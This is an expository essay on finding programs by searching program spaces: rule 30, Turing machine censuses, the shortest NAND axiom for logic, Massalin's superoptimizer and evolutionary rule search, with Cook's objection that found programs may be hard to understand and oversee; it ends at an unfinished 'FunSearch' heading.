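# Searching the space of simple programs for useful ones, and why people struggle to understand what is found

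## Searching for programs instead of writing them

People usually write a computer program by deciding what it should do and working out the instructions one by one. They can also search a large collection of very small programs for one that already does what they want. Stephen Wolfram, the physicist whose company makes the mathematical software Mathematica, calls this mining the computational universe. A *found program* is one obtained by searching a space of candidates for one that meets a stated criterion, rather than by design.

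Others have arrived at similar methods in their own ways. Engineers have evolved electronic circuits by mutation and selection, compiler writers have used computers to search for the fastest sequence of machine instructions, and more recently researchers have had language models propose the candidates. Search appeals to all of them because it can find a program nobody would have thought of. But if nobody thought of it, perhaps nobody can explain it, and people may then have no good way to monitor what it does.

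### Cellular automata and rule 30

Much of the discussion concerns two kinds of very small program. A *cellular automaton* is a row or grid of cells that all change colour at once under one rule, which depends only on neighbouring cells. John von Neumann studied such systems while looking for ones that could reproduce themselves, as Durham (1985) recounted in *Explorations in the Cellular Microworld*, and most later research used cells laid out on a plane. Wolfram studied a simpler case, with a single row, two colours, and a rule that sets each cell's new colour from its own colour and those of the cells to its left and right. He called these automata "elementary" because their rules are as simple as possible, as he explains in *A New Kind of Science* (2002).

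The best known of them is rule 30. Write 1 for a black cell and 0 for a white one. Then

new cell = left XOR (centre OR right),

where OR gives 1 if at least one of its two inputs is 1, and XOR gives 1 if exactly one of them is. In plain words: if the cell and its right-hand neighbour are both white, the cell takes the colour of its left-hand neighbour, and otherwise it takes the opposite of that colour.

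Start with one black cell in an endless white row. The cell just to its left has a white left neighbour and a black right neighbour, so its new value is 0 XOR (0 OR 1) = 1. The black cell itself gives 0 XOR (1 OR 0) = 1, and the cell to its right gives 1 XOR (0 OR 0) = 1. After one step, therefore, there are three black cells. In the next step the middle one turns white, since 1 XOR (1 OR 1) = 0. Four steps of this arithmetic give:

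```
start    0 0 0 0 1 0 0 0 0
step 1   0 0 0 1 1 1 0 0 0
step 2   0 0 1 1 0 0 1 0 0
step 3   0 1 1 0 1 1 1 1 0
step 4   1 1 0 0 1 0 0 0 1
```

Parts of this pattern are easy to predict. A line of algebra shows that every row from step 2 onwards begins, at its left edge, with black, black, white. The middle column, however, starts 1, 1, 0, 1, 1 and continues without any evident order. Wolfram counts it among the best generators of apparent randomness.

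The number 30 is a complete description of the rule. A cell and its two neighbours can have eight combinations of colours, and a rule has to give a new colour for each:

| Left, centre, right | 111 | 110 | 101 | 100 | 011 | 010 | 001 | 000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New cell | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The bottom row is 00011110, which read in base 2 is 16 + 8 + 4 + 2 = 30. Eight choices between two colours make 2^8 = 256 possible rules, and Wolfram numbers them from 0 to 255 in this way. Anyone can write out a rule from its number and run all 256 on a computer.

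### Turing machines, and how many there are

A *Turing machine* has a head that moves along a tape of coloured cells, reading and writing as it goes. The head has a finite number of internal states, and for each combination of state and cell colour, a fixed table gives a colour to write, a direction to move (left or right) and a next state. Wolfram points out that machines with just two states and two colours can already do something non-trivial, although theorists usually imagine building machines for particular tasks, with a great many of each.

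In *P vs. NP and the Difficulty of Computation* (2026), Wolfram makes a Turing machine compute by writing a whole number in binary on its tape and starting the head at the right-hand end. The run stops when the head moves further right than where it started, and the digits then on the tape are the answer. One such machine adds 1 to the number.

| State | Reads | Writes | Moves | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
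| A | 1 | 0 | left | A |
| A | 0 | 1 | right | B |
| B | 0 | 0 | right | B |
| B | 1 | any | any | any |

If the machine is given 3, which is 11 in binary, the head moves left in state A, changing both 1s to 0s, until it reaches a blank cell and writes a 1 there. It then moves right in state B over the zeros until it runs off the right-hand end. The tape now reads 100, which is 4. Schoolchildren carry in the same way when they add. The machine never uses the last line of the table, so that line can be filled in any way.

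A *program space* is the set of all programs of a given kind and size. A Turing machine's rule table has one line for each combination of state and colour, so a machine with s states and k colours has ks lines. Each line specifies one of k colours, one of s states and one of 2 directions, which makes 2ks options per line and (2ks)^(ks) possible machines. With two colours, there are 8^4 = 4,096 machines with two states, 12^6 (just under 3 million) with three, and 16^8 (about 4.3 billion) with four. *Simple binary Turing machines, their numbering, behaviour and output* includes a table that gives more than 10^42 machines for five states and five colours, which is too many for any computer ever to run them all.

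Most tiny programs do nothing interesting, so one has to search for those that do. When Wolfram started the 4,096 smallest machines on a blank tape, all but 12 became repetitive. With three states and two colours, only about 0.37% of machines were non-repetitive, and their patterns were always nested, meaning that smaller copies of a pattern recur inside it.

### A space, a criterion and a search

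Mining requires a space of programs, a criterion for success, and a way of going through the space. An *exhaustive search* runs every program in the space and checks whether it meets the criterion. For example, the space could be the 4,096 two-state machines, and the criterion could be that a machine turns n into n + 1. Wolfram reports in *Towards a Theory of Bugs* (2026) that 17 of these machines meet that criterion. Eight of the 17 are the machine above with its idle line filled in the eight possible ways.

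The criterion "turns n into n + 1" is a *specification*, a statement of what a program must do on every input. A search cannot test a program on every whole number, because there are infinitely many, so it runs each candidate on a finite list of inputs and scores the answers. The procedure that does the scoring is the *evaluator*. A program can pass the evaluator's tests and still violate the specification on some number outside the list. Wolfram ruled this out for his 17 machines with formal proofs that cover every n, which was feasible because the machines are so simple.

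He also observes that every program is, in one sense, its own perfect specification, since it always does what its table has it do. But people want a specification that is easier to understand than the program, such as the formula n + 1, and a program has a bug only if it fails to match a specification of that kind. For some purposes, nobody has one. Wolfram's 2011 talk *Imagining the Future with A New Kind of Science* describes a search for rules that generate music in various styles, where the final test is whether listeners like the result.

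A *guided search* tries only some of the programs in a space, using the scores of earlier candidates to choose the next ones. Wolfram distrusts this method because he thinks anyone who narrows a search builds in assumptions about where the interesting cases lie. He prefers a "mindless search" of many cases to a clever search of a few. In the technology pages of his 2002 book, he even calls exhaustive search essentially the only way to find what one wants among simple programs, though he allows that guided search occasionally works.

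The counts above limit how far a search can go. Wolfram wrote in 2002 that computers could often look at trillions of cases, which is enough to cover two-colour Turing machines with up to about four states, but not the ten trillion with five. Even a complete search can fail, because the wanted program may not be in the space. Wolfram concedes that a direct search for a particular technology can always get stuck. He recommends studying what simple programs do in general, so that people can later pick one that meets a need, much as chemists pick a substance from a library of known ones. He now calls this study "ruliology". In *What Is Ruliology?* (2026), he compares it to the study of liquid crystals, which physicists and chemists had to do well before anyone could use them in displays.

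### The contrast with engineering

An engineer who builds a bridge or a payroll program combines parts whose behavior is already known, and checks at each stage that the whole will work as expected from those parts. Wolfram describes this as a dependence on predictability, in which something like a simple formula can capture how each element behaves. He argues that because engineers confine themselves to systems whose behavior they can predict, they have used "only a tiny and quite unrepresentative fraction" of the systems possible in principle. In his view, living things look so much more intricate than machines because nature is not restricted in this way.

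People can find a useful program by searching without foreseeing how it will work, as long as they can recognise success. Wolfram cites as precedent the way people have long searched the natural world, testing substances that nobody designed. Thomas Edison tested thousands of materials as lamp filaments in 1879, and Paul Ehrlich tested 606 substances for chemotherapy in 1910. For decades it has been routine to try hundreds or thousands of compounds when looking for a drug or a catalyst. Wolfram thinks searching simple programs is different mainly because it is more systematic, since one can list the candidates in order and miss none.

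In several of Wolfram's own examples in the same note, design caught up with search or overtook it. In the late 1950s mathematicians searched through polynomials to find certain shift-register sequences (long, random-looking strings of digits from simple circuits) and some error-correcting codes, but most later codes came from explicit mathematical construction. Searches have occasionally found optimal circuits for adding and sorting, but people have more often built them or improved them gradually. These examples suggest that ordinary reasoning can sometimes reach what people first found by search, though they don't count against searching.

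### How the idea developed

Wolfram did his first major computer experiments on cellular automata late in 1981 and published his first paper on them in July 1983. He was not yet looking for technology. *Statistical Mechanics of Cellular Automata* (1983) treats the elementary rules as models of how order arises in physical systems. According to its abstract, simple starting rows either settle to a uniform state or produce self-similar patterns. Rule 30 does neither, and in 1984 Wolfram picked it out as a source of randomness through a small systematic search, an early case of a program that he found and then put to use.

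*A New Kind of Science* turned the practice into a general proposal. In the section on technology in chapter 12, Wolfram predicts that the most important practical effect of the work will be to give people a vast new range of systems to use. By then the developers of Mathematica had found some of its algorithms by search, including methods for evaluating functions and for numerical integration. In a 2010 Big Think interview, Wolfram said that such searches supplied an increasing fraction of the software's new algorithms, and in 2012 he wrote in Xconomy's *Looking to the Future of A New Kind of Science* that his company had done this countless times. He was describing his own company's product, and he gave no figure for the fraction.

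Wolfram made the case for searching most plainly in *A New Kind of Science: A 15-Year View* (2017), which advises readers to "just define what you want, and then search for it" instead of building anything. He found it sobering that a person can tell that a tiny program does what it should and still have no real idea how it works. Analysis may explain some part of the program, and even show that part to be clever, but Wolfram thinks there is no way to understand the whole. He ties this to *computational irreducibility*, the impossibility of learning a process's outcome with substantially less work than running it. People could restrict their technology to things whose operation they understand, but he says they would then give up most of what the computational universe has to offer.

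### Cook's objection

The mathematician John D. Cook objected to Wolfram's proposal on his blog in 2011, because programs found this way would be hard to understand. He asked readers to suppose they had found a program that appeared to control a nuclear reactor optimally, and asked how they would know what it does. "You didn't write it; you found it," he wrote. Nobody had designed the program to run reactors, and someone had only noticed that it seemed to. Cook saw the tiny programs that Wolfram marvels at as a demonstration of how hard arbitrary programs are to understand, even when they are tiny. He expected that a program too powerful for humans to design would probably also be too hard for them to understand thoroughly.

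Cook doubted that computer science could help much, because it has been proved that no program can decide, for every other program, whether it will ever stop. The remaining option is experiment, which he compared to squeezing an extract from a plant root and testing it for medicinal properties, rather than designing a drug. Wolfram makes nearly the same comparison, but to recommend the approach.

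A reader objected that this was too gloomy. Modern type systems let a programmer attach conditions to parts of a program, which a computer checks before the program runs. The most expressive kind, dependent types, can state conditions about particular values. The reader wrote that such tools can't solve the halting problem but can provide strong guarantees, and that perhaps someone could work out a type theory for cellular automata. Cook replied that he looked forward to progress along those lines, and offered a three-line program that no one understands well.

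Both have a point. The halting theorem rules out a single method that works for all programs, but it doesn't rule out proofs about particular ones. The adding machine above, for example, stops on every input because a whole number has only finitely many 1s for the head to pass. However, being able to prove this for some programs doesn't guarantee a proof for a given reactor controller, and Cook's three-line program shows that shortness helps less than one would hope.

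Despite their difference in tone, neither Cook nor Wolfram expects people to fully understand a typical found program. They disagree about what testing can establish. Wolfram assumes we can tell that the program does what we want, and that only how it does so remains obscure. Cook doubts we can tell even that much, and writes that the program "(apparently)" solves the problem. A program can satisfy an evaluator without meeting a specification, and that difference is crucial for a reactor.

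### The argument in parts

Neither man lays the worry out as a chain of steps. To get from "someone found this program" to "people cannot oversee it", one needs something like the following premises:

1. People select found programs only by their results.
2. The behaviour of found programs often has no shortcut.
3. People cannot understand what has no shortcut.
4. People cannot oversee what they cannot understand.

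If all four premises hold, people often cannot oversee found programs. The conclusion includes "often" because the second premise does, so even a sound argument of this form would not show that every found program is impossible to oversee.

A search that keeps or discards programs only by their scores doesn't explain how the chosen program works. An explanation may still exist, and people can look for it afterward. Wolfram selected rule 30 for its apparent randomness, and he and others have studied it ever since. A search can also reward more than results, for instance by preferring short programs, and someone can ask for a proof before using the program it finds.

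How often shortcuts are missing depends partly on which programs one counts. Nearly all of the smallest Turing machines behave simply, but the programs worth keeping may well be the exceptions. Wolfram argues in his 2002 book that a simple purpose doesn't indicate simple behaviour, because systems can sometimes meet a simple constraint only by doing something fairly complex. But he concedes in the same passage that if people can state a program's purpose briefly, they can also summarise at least part of what it does briefly.

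That concession bears on the premise that people can't understand a program if there is no shortcut for predicting what it does. The premise is much more plausible if understanding means foreseeing every cell, which nobody can do for rule 30, than if it means being able to say why a particular feature holds. Anyone who follows the algebra for rule 30's left edge completely understands that part of the pattern. Oversight may need only this second kind of understanding, since an operator of Cook's controller would want to know why it never lets the core overheat and might not care about the rest.

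The last premise is about people and institutions more than about programs. Doctors have prescribed drugs whose action nobody could explain, relying on trials and on monitoring their patients. Wolfram cites such drugs as a familiar precedent for technology that people find instead of building. Cook's reactor example also responds to this precedent, because a reactor controller's first failure may be so severe that the operator has no chance to apply what it taught.

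## What exhaustive search finds

Someone doing an exhaustive search lists the candidate programs in a fixed order, discards any that never stop or duplicate another, tests the rest against the criterion, and ranks those that pass by size or speed. Most of this is routine, but it is hard to tell a program that never stops from one that is merely slow.

### A census of two-state machines

In January 2026 Wolfram published a census of the 4,096 Turing machines with two states and two colours. As in the setup described earlier, the input is a binary number on the tape. The machines are easy to list because each has a number that encodes its table. Wolfram ran them all on successive whole numbers and found that 2,017 stop on every input. The other 2,079 each run for ever on at least one input, and the first such input is always 8 or less.

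Two machines count as duplicates here if they compute the same function, giving the same output for every input. The 4,096 machines compute only 350 distinct functions, of which 189 are defined on every input. The machines are spread very unevenly among these functions. The identity function, which returns its input unchanged, is computed by 299 machines, while 105 of the 189 functions are computed by just one machine each.

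The identity function also shows why ranking matters. Some machines return a number unchanged in the easiest way, by leaving the tape alone and stopping after one step. Machine 378 also returns every number unchanged, but its head first goes back and forth over the tape like a binary counter. On a number with n binary digits, it can take 2^(n+2) − 3 steps. Given 127, which is seven 1s in binary, it runs for 509 steps.

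### Showing that nothing better exists

When a search covers a whole space, failing to find something shows that it isn't there. Wolfram identified eight functions for which even the fastest two-state machine needs about 2n² steps on the worst n-digit input. He checked every two-state machine, so no faster one exists for these functions. Computer scientists call this kind of result a lower bound, and they have usually found lower bounds very hard to prove by general reasoning. A guided search can't establish one, because a better program might be in the part of the space it skipped.

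The bound applies only to the space searched. In the census of three-state machines, one function has only a single machine that computes it, apart from an equivalent twin, and that machine's worst-case running time grows exponentially with the length of the input. But 2,220 four-state machines also compute the function, and one of them never needs more than about seven steps on long inputs. For another slow three-state machine, Wolfram found 1,602 four-state machines that compute the same function, and none is significantly faster. He could not have told from the three-state results alone which of the two functions had a much faster four-state machine.

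With three states, he also had trouble deciding which machines stop. He gave each of the 2,985,984 machines the number 1 as input and ran it for a million steps. Slightly more than half stopped, all within 53 steps. Most of the others had settled into a repeating motion, and the remaining 1,938 were producing nested patterns that grow forever, so he could be confident about which machines stop for that one input.

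Checking that a machine stops on every input is harder, because a machine can stop on every number up to 150 and then run for ever on 151. Wolfram estimates that about 1,455,560 three-state machines always stop and that they compute 18,429 distinct functions. These totals assume that no machine first fails to stop on an input above 2 million, and that no machine runs for more than 100 million steps and then stops. The totals are probably right or very close.

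### Many machines, fewer methods

Small spaces can contain surprisingly many successes. No one-state machine computes n + 1, but 17 two-state machines do. Wolfram counts 8,934 with three states and more than 9 million with four. The share of machines that succeed falls as the space grows, from roughly one in 240 with two states to one in 330 with three and one in 470 with four.

Many of the 8,934 three-state machines work the same way. Any of the 17 two-state machines can be turned into a three-state machine by adding a state that the head never enters. The new state needs two lines in the table, and each can be filled in 12 ways without changing what the machine does, so each two-state machine has 144 three-state versions. Together these make up 17 × 144 = 2,448 of the 8,934, more than a quarter. Most of the 8,934 work in fairly simple ways, although some reach the same answer by a very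 roundabout route. Wolfram also had to exclude machines that add 1 correctly to a long run of numbers and then get one wrong.

### The shortest axiom for logic

The same method works on equations. In January 2000 Wolfram used it to look for the simplest axiom for Boolean algebra, the algebra of true and false. He describes the search in *Logic, Explainability and the Future of Understanding* (2018).

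All of Boolean algebra can be written with one operation, NAND. The NAND of p and q, written p · q, is false if both are true, and true otherwise. An equation is a single axiom for Boolean algebra if NAND satisfies it and every other equation true of NAND follows from it. Henry Sheffer gave three equations in 1913 that together were enough, and Carew Meredith spent nearly twenty years reducing them to two shorter ones. Mathematicians knew that one equation could be enough, but the shortest anyone had written with NAND had 105 symbols, according to *Short Single Axioms for Boolean Algebra* (McCune, Veroff and colleagues, 2002).

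A quick way to eliminate a candidate is to find a wrong model, meaning an operation that satisfies the equation but doesn't behave like NAND. For example, NAND satisfies p · q = q · p, but so does AND, so the equation can't be used to prove anything that distinguishes them. If p and q have two possible values, only NAND and its close relative NOR satisfy the equation ((p · p) · q) · (q · p) = q. With three values, however, another operation satisfies it, and Boolean algebra has no three-valued version, so this candidate fails too.

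Wolfram worked upwards by the number of NANDs. Nothing with four or fewer survived. Fourteen candidates with five NANDs looked promising for a few hours, until further tests eliminated every one. There were 288,684 candidates with six, and his tests left 25 of them, including

((p · q) · r) · (p · ((p · r) · p)) = r.

Small models can only rule a candidate out, because a larger wrong model might always exist. Someone therefore had to prove that one of the 25 was enough to derive a known set of axioms. Wolfram sent the list to a group that included William McCune and Robert Veroff, who used a theorem prover called Otter. It derived all three of Sheffer's equations from one candidate in 66 steps. The group also proved that a second candidate, the mirror image of the equation above, is sufficient.

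Wolfram says that he proved both equations on his own computer, and people have disagreed about the credit. Matthew Szudzik (2018), writing to a mailing list on the foundations of mathematics, withdrew his earlier statement that Wolfram had been unable to prove the axiom. The result itself is not in doubt. The Lean community, which develops mathematics in a form that a computer can check, has published a checked proof of one of the equations. The steps are easy to check, but Wolfram says that nobody has made much progress in understanding why they work.

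McCune's group also proved that no shorter equation would do. Their programs generated every candidate with fewer than six NANDs. After they had removed the ones that simple arguments exclude, everything left was a special case of one of eight equations, all of the form

(y · x) · (x · w) = x,

where w stands for some further expression. One wrong model disposes of all eight. It has four values, which one can write as 00, 01, 10 and 11. To combine two of them, take the last digit of the second value followed by the first digit of the first, so that ab · cd = da.

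Now let x be ab, y be cd and w be ef. Then y · x = bc and x · w = fa, so (y · x) · (x · w) = bc · fa = ab = x. The equation therefore holds whatever w is. But in this model 00 · 01 = 10 while 01 · 00 = 00, and NAND gives the same answer in either order. So none of the eight equations or their special cases can be an axiom for Boolean algebra.

The search established how short the axiom can be before it established how many axioms have that length. In 2002, McCune and colleagues had yet to determine whether 16 equations with six NANDs were axioms. Wolfram wrote in 2018 that only two of his 25 candidates had survived, but Veroff's web page *Simple Axiom Systems for Boolean Algebra* (2000) has proofs for two more, added in 2016. So at least four of the 25 work.

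Successes were much rarer here than among the machines that add 1. Wolfram estimates that someone listing axiom systems from the simplest upwards would reach logic at about the 100,000th. Jonathan Gorard, who ran a similar enumeration with him in 2017, recalls finding it at around number 50,000, after group theory at around 30,000. Most of the earlier systems were completely barren.

### The shortest machine code

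Alexia Massalin's *Superoptimizer* (1987) applied exhaustive search to machine code. Her program took a short piece of code as its specification and looked for the shortest sequence of instructions that computes the same function. It tried all sequences of one instruction, then all sequences of two, and so on, using a chosen subset of the processor's instructions.

One of Massalin's examples is the sign function, which returns −1 for a negative number, 0 for zero and 1 for a positive number. The obvious program compares the number with zero and jumps to a different place depending on the result. A standard compiler of the time produced nine instructions for it on a Motorola 68020 processor, and Massalin thought a clever programmer could manage six. The search found a program with four instructions and no jumps.

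The program uses two registers, which are storage slots in the processor. Register d0 holds the input and d1 can start with anything in it. It also relies on the carry flag, a single bit that records whether the last addition or subtraction overflowed. Here is what happens to three inputs:

| Instruction | Effect | Input −5 | Input 0 | Input 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| add d0,d0 | Doubles the input; the carry becomes its sign bit | carry = 1 | carry = 0 | carry = 0 |
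| subx d1,d1 | Subtracts d1 and the carry from d1 | d1 = −1 | d1 = 0 | d1 = 0 |
| negx d0 | Negates d0; the carry becomes 1 unless the input was 0 | carry = 1 | carry = 0 | carry = 1 |
| addx d1,d1 | Doubles d1 and adds the carry | d1 = −1 | d1 = 0 | d1 = 1 |

The second instruction subtracts both d1 and the carry from d1, which sets d1 to 0 or −1 depending on the sign bit, whatever d1 held before. It looks pointless to a reader who overlooks the carry, because subtracting a number from itself gives zero. The third instruction also seems to have no purpose, because it negates the input and the program never uses the negated value. The program uses only the carry that the negation produces. Massalin called the logic "really convoluted", though a reader with the table can follow it in a few minutes.

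Faster testing made the search practical. Her first version compared a complete logical description of each candidate with that of the original program. It tested about 40 programs a second and could search programs of up to three instructions. The later version ran each candidate on chosen inputs instead, and tested 50,000 programs a second. For the sign function, it started with −1000, 0 and 456, which rule out most wrong programs immediately, and then tried every number from −1024 to 1024. It also skipped any program containing a sequence of instructions that a shorter sequence could replace, since such a program can't be the shortest.

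Testing candidates on only a few inputs can let a wrong program through, so Massalin inspected the winners by hand and reported that she had yet to find an incorrect one. (Later superoptimisers check equivalence automatically.) A correct program passes every test, so testing can't reject one. The claim that no shorter program exists using the chosen instructions is therefore safer than the claim that the winner is correct.

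In *Eliminating Branches using a Superoptimizer and the GNU C Compiler*, Granlund and Kenner (1992) describe a faster superoptimiser, which they used to search for ways to compare numbers without jumps on IBM's RS/6000 processor. Some of the processor's architects had led them to believe that no suitable sequence of instructions existed for many of these comparisons. The search found one for each of the sixteen, none longer than three instructions, including some that these architects had not foreseen. Granlund and Kenner added the results to GCC, a widely used compiler.

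### A random-number generator among 256 rules

Rule 30 had to meet a looser criterion. Wolfram picked it from the elementary cellular automata because its output looked random, and his company later used its middle column to generate random integers in Mathematica. For that purpose, the digits only need to pass statistical tests, such as whether 0s and 1s appear equally often and whether any short block of digits is unusually common.

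He also proposed using the column to encrypt messages, which is a more demanding use. The sender keeps the starting row secret, because anyone who has it can compute the rest of the column. An eavesdropper who learns part of the column must not be able to recover the row much faster than by trying every possibility. Willi Meier and Othmar Staffelbach showed in 1991 that rule 30 does not meet this requirement.

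One can see the weakness in the rule itself. Because XOR undoes itself, the formula for a new cell can be turned round:

left = new cell XOR (centre OR right).

Anyone who knows two neighbouring columns can therefore calculate the column to their left, and then the one to the left of that. In the pattern grown from a single black cell, the middle column starts 1, 1, 0, 1, 1 and the column to its right starts 0, 1, 0, 1. The formula gives the first four cells of the column on the left: 1 XOR (1 OR 0) = 0, then 0 XOR (1 OR 1) = 1, then 1 XOR (0 OR 0) = 1, then 1 XOR (1 OR 1) = 0.

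An eavesdropper knows only the middle column and must guess the cells to its right in the starting row. Running the rule forward from that guess gives the column to the right of the middle one, and the reversed formula then gives the left half of the starting row. If the guess was wrong, the resulting row won't reproduce later parts of the middle column. On a ring of 101 cells, the eavesdropper has to guess 50 cells instead of 100, which cuts the number of possibilities from 2^100 to 2^50.

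The true number is even lower. When the centre cell is black, the colour of its right-hand neighbour doesn't affect the formula's result, so many guesses lead to the same left half. Meier and Staffelbach took advantage of this. Output that looks random can therefore be much less secure than you would expect from the number of possible starting rows.

### How far exhaustive search reaches

There are (4s)^(2s) two-colour Turing machines with s states, by the formula given earlier. Going from s states to s + 1 multiplies this number by 16(s + 1)² × (1 + 1/s)^(2s), a factor that grows with s. The final column below assumes a computer that can test a billion machines a second, which is optimistic because each machine has to run on many inputs.

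| States | Two-colour machines | Growth over previous size | Time to search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2,985,984 | 729 times | 0.003 seconds |
| 4 | 4.3 billion | 1,438 times | 4 seconds |
| 5 | 10.2 trillion | 2,384 times | 2.8 hours |
| 6 | 3.7 × 10^16 | 3,566 times | 14 months |
| 7 | 1.8 × 10^20 | 4,985 times | 5,800 years |

At this end of the table, a computer a thousand times faster would not gain even one more state in the same time.

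Machines small enough to enumerate may be too small to do anything people care about, and Wolfram's own results give this objection some support. No two-state machine computes n + 2. Fourteen three-state machines do, but no three-state machine computes n + 3. No machine with up to four states doubles or squares a number.

Wolfram attributes these last failures to a mismatch between what is simple in mathematics and what is simple for a Turing machine. Doubling fails for a more specific reason. His machines use the same colour for a blank cell and the digit 0, so nothing on the tape marks where a number ends. If a machine could double every number, then given 1 it would stop after visiting a finite number of cells. If the input also had a 1 far to the left of those cells, the head would do exactly the same thing and stop without reaching the distant 1, which doubling should have moved one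 place. This argument holds however many states the machine has, and it also rules out squaring.

Adding a third colour for blanks gets around this limit for doubling. A machine with three states can then carry each digit one place to the left, detect the end, and return. An apparent limit on small programs can therefore come from the choice of encoding. There are 18^9 machines with three states and three colours, or about 198 billion, and a modern computer could search them all.

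The objection is harder to answer for more ambitious problems. A program that finds the shortest route between towns must first separate the towns from the distances, and it is hard to see how a table of eight lines could do that. A larger machine can store the answers to any finite list of cases, but its table grows in proportion to the list. Wolfram doesn't claim that his census settles the P versus NP question, which is, roughly, whether every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve. That question concerns machines of every size and inputs of every length, and results for one size may be a poor guide to the next, as with the function that needed exponential time with three states and almost none with four.

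Small universal machines, which can carry out any computation given suitable input, don't make the search any easier. Wolfram suspected that a machine with two states and three colours was universal, and in 2007 a proof won the prize he had offered for one. A space of fewer than 3 million machines therefore contains one that can, in principle, solve the route problem. But someone would have to supply the route-finding program as part of the input, so they would have to search inputs instead of machines.

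The choice of building blocks matters more than the number of states. Six NANDs were enough for an axiom of logic, and four instructions for the sign function, because NAND and the 68020's instructions each do a lot. With less convenient building blocks, the same search can take too long. Szudzik (2015) doubted that computers in 2000 were fast enough to find the shortest single axiom written with AND, OR and NOT.

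The running time of Massalin's search also grew exponentially with program length, and in several hours on her machine it reached programs of about twelve instructions. She obtained longer programs by dividing the problem into parts. The longest she reports converts an eight-digit decimal number to binary in 18 instructions, and she obtained it in three parts.

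## Guided search in spaces too large to enumerate

When a space is too large to enumerate, a guided search can still work if programs that look alike tend to score alike.

In a cellular automaton with three colours, 0 (blank), 1 and 2, a rule gives a new colour for each of the 27 combinations of a cell and its two neighbours. If three blank cells must always give a blank cell, 26 entries are free, which makes 3^26, or about 2.5 trillion, rules. Suppose someone wants one particular rule, and the evaluator returns the number of correct entries in a candidate. They can change one entry at a time and keep any change that raises the count. Each entry has two alternatives, so 52 trials are always enough. But if the evaluator returns only whether the whole rule is right, a candidate with 25 correct entries scores the same as one with none, and they can do no better than test the rules one by one.

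Real programs often behave more like the all-or-nothing case. In the machine that adds 1, changing the idle line changes none of the answers, so the score doesn't indicate what to try next. Yet if the machine writes 0 instead of 1 when it reads a 0 in state A, it gets every number wrong. *Contrastive Concept-Tree Search for LLM-Assisted Algorithm Discovery* (Leleu, Gunathilaka and colleagues, 2026) argues that the difficulty remains when a language model writes the candidates, because there is still no clear sense in which programs are near each other or vary smoothly.

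### Evolving a rule one entry at a time

In *Why Does Biological Evolution Work?*, Wolfram (2024) studied a guided search small enough to follow by hand. The search starts from the blank rule, in which every entry gives 0, and runs each rule on a row with a single cell of colour 1. A rule's score is the lifetime of its pattern, the number of rows before everything is blank. At each step the search changes one entry at random and keeps the change unless the pattern dies sooner than before or goes on for ever.

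There are 52 possible first changes. With one coloured cell in the row, the rule uses only three of the free entries: 001, 010 and 100, where the digits are the colours of the left, centre and right cells. The 46 changes to the other 23 entries have no effect. Three of the remaining changes put a single 1 in the next row, and that 1 then reproduces itself for ever. The other three put a 2 there. The rule has no entry yet that turns a 2 into a coloured cell, so the pattern dies one row later and the lifetime rises from 1 to 2.

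After that, progress takes two changes at a time. Here is one route to a lifetime of 3:

| Change | Rows produced | Lifetime |
|---|---|---|
| Blank rule | 1 | 1 |
| 010 now gives 2 | 1, then 2 | 2 |
| 001 now gives 2 | 1, then 22 | 2 |
| 022 now gives 2 | 1, then 22, then 2 | 3 |

The change to 001 doesn't increase the lifetime by itself. The change to 022 wouldn't either if it came earlier, because that combination doesn't occur until the pattern contains two 2s side by side. A search that accepted only improvements would therefore stop at a lifetime of 2. This search also accepts neutral changes, so it can accumulate them until one more change increases the lifetime.

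Wolfram's runs reached rules with lifetimes of 107, 162 and 723. The runs typically made no progress for long stretches and then jumped to a longer lifetime, often because of a single change. In one run, the final rule used only 18 of its 26 entries. Each of the other eight could take any of three values, so 3^8 = 6,561 different rules produce the same pattern.

To see what the search missed, Wolfram turned to a space he could also enumerate, the 524,288 two-colour rules in which a cell depends on two neighbours on each side and left and right are treated alike. These rules produce 77 distinct patterns that eventually die, and mutation from the blank rule can reach all but two of them. Even here, a rule's lifetime is a poor guide to the lifetimes of similar rules, since one mutation can increase it from 1 to 65, the longest in the space.

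Without the symmetry requirement there are about 2 billion rules, with lifetimes of up to 308, but the same procedure never gets past a lifetime of 1. Five entries decide what a single black cell turns into. If exactly one of them gives black, every later row is also a single black cell, perhaps shifted, so the pattern never dies and the search rejects the rule. Any rule with a longer finite life needs at least two of the five entries to give black, and a search that changes one entry at a time can't get from none to two without passing through one. Symmetry had helped because it forced mirror-image entries to change together.

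A larger space can also help a guided search by giving it more ways to escape when it gets stuck, even though it makes exhaustive search hopeless. Wolfram searched for rules that produce a pattern lasting exactly 50 steps. Many three-colour rules do, but the search usually got stuck at lifetimes close to 50. With four colours, there are about 10^38 rules, and the search usually succeeded.

Wolfram suspects that adaptive evolution works because the scores around any given rule look more or less random, so among many directions some will probably lead to higher scores. The scores look random because nobody can predict a rule's behaviour without running it. He adds that the scores also need some regularity for a search to follow. The two-billion-rule space supports this, because the failures there line up and block every route.

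As with the Turing machines, the evaluator can't always determine whether a run will end. Wolfram found a three-colour rule that dies out after 10,863 steps, with no obvious sign beforehand that it will. An evaluator that stopped after a few thousand steps would wrongly discard it as never dying out.

### Populations and idle code

Genetic programming applies mutation and selection to a population of programs, often written as expressions. The evaluator scores each program, and the better ones become parents. Another operator, crossover, replaces a piece of one parent with a piece of another. Crossing x × x + 1 with 3 × (x − 2) might give x × x + (x − 2). Mutation and crossover change a program "without knowledge of what it computes", as Peng, Lan and colleagues (2026) put it in *AgenticEvolve*, so many of the children are useless. The programs also tend to fill up with code that does nothing,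 such as a long expression multiplied by zero. Practitioners call this bloat. One explanation is that crossover is less likely to damage a program if most of its code is idle, so programs with a lot of idle code have more children that still work. The unused entries in Wolfram's rules are also idle code, but a rule table has a fixed size.

*Revisiting the Edge of Chaos* describes a genetic algorithm that searches a space of 2^128 cellular automaton rules, and explains that if the test rows lean slightly towards one colour, rules that favour that colour score slightly higher. The algorithm keeps the 50 best rules however small their lead, so a minor bias in the tests can fill the early population with one kind of rule.

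Populations can also become too uniform. Houghton (2025), in *Cooperation guides evolution in a minimal model of biological evolution*, ran Wolfram's three-colour model with populations of 100 rules. With mutation alone, the median run reached a best lifetime of 40. With crossover and groups of four selected by their combined score, the median was 48.5. It was 149 when groups were selected by their best member's score instead. Houghton attributes the gain to diversity, because weaker rules survived long enough to contribute. In a typical run, 97 of the 100 rules ended with the same lifetime under the combined score, compared with 29 under the best-member score.

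### FunSearch

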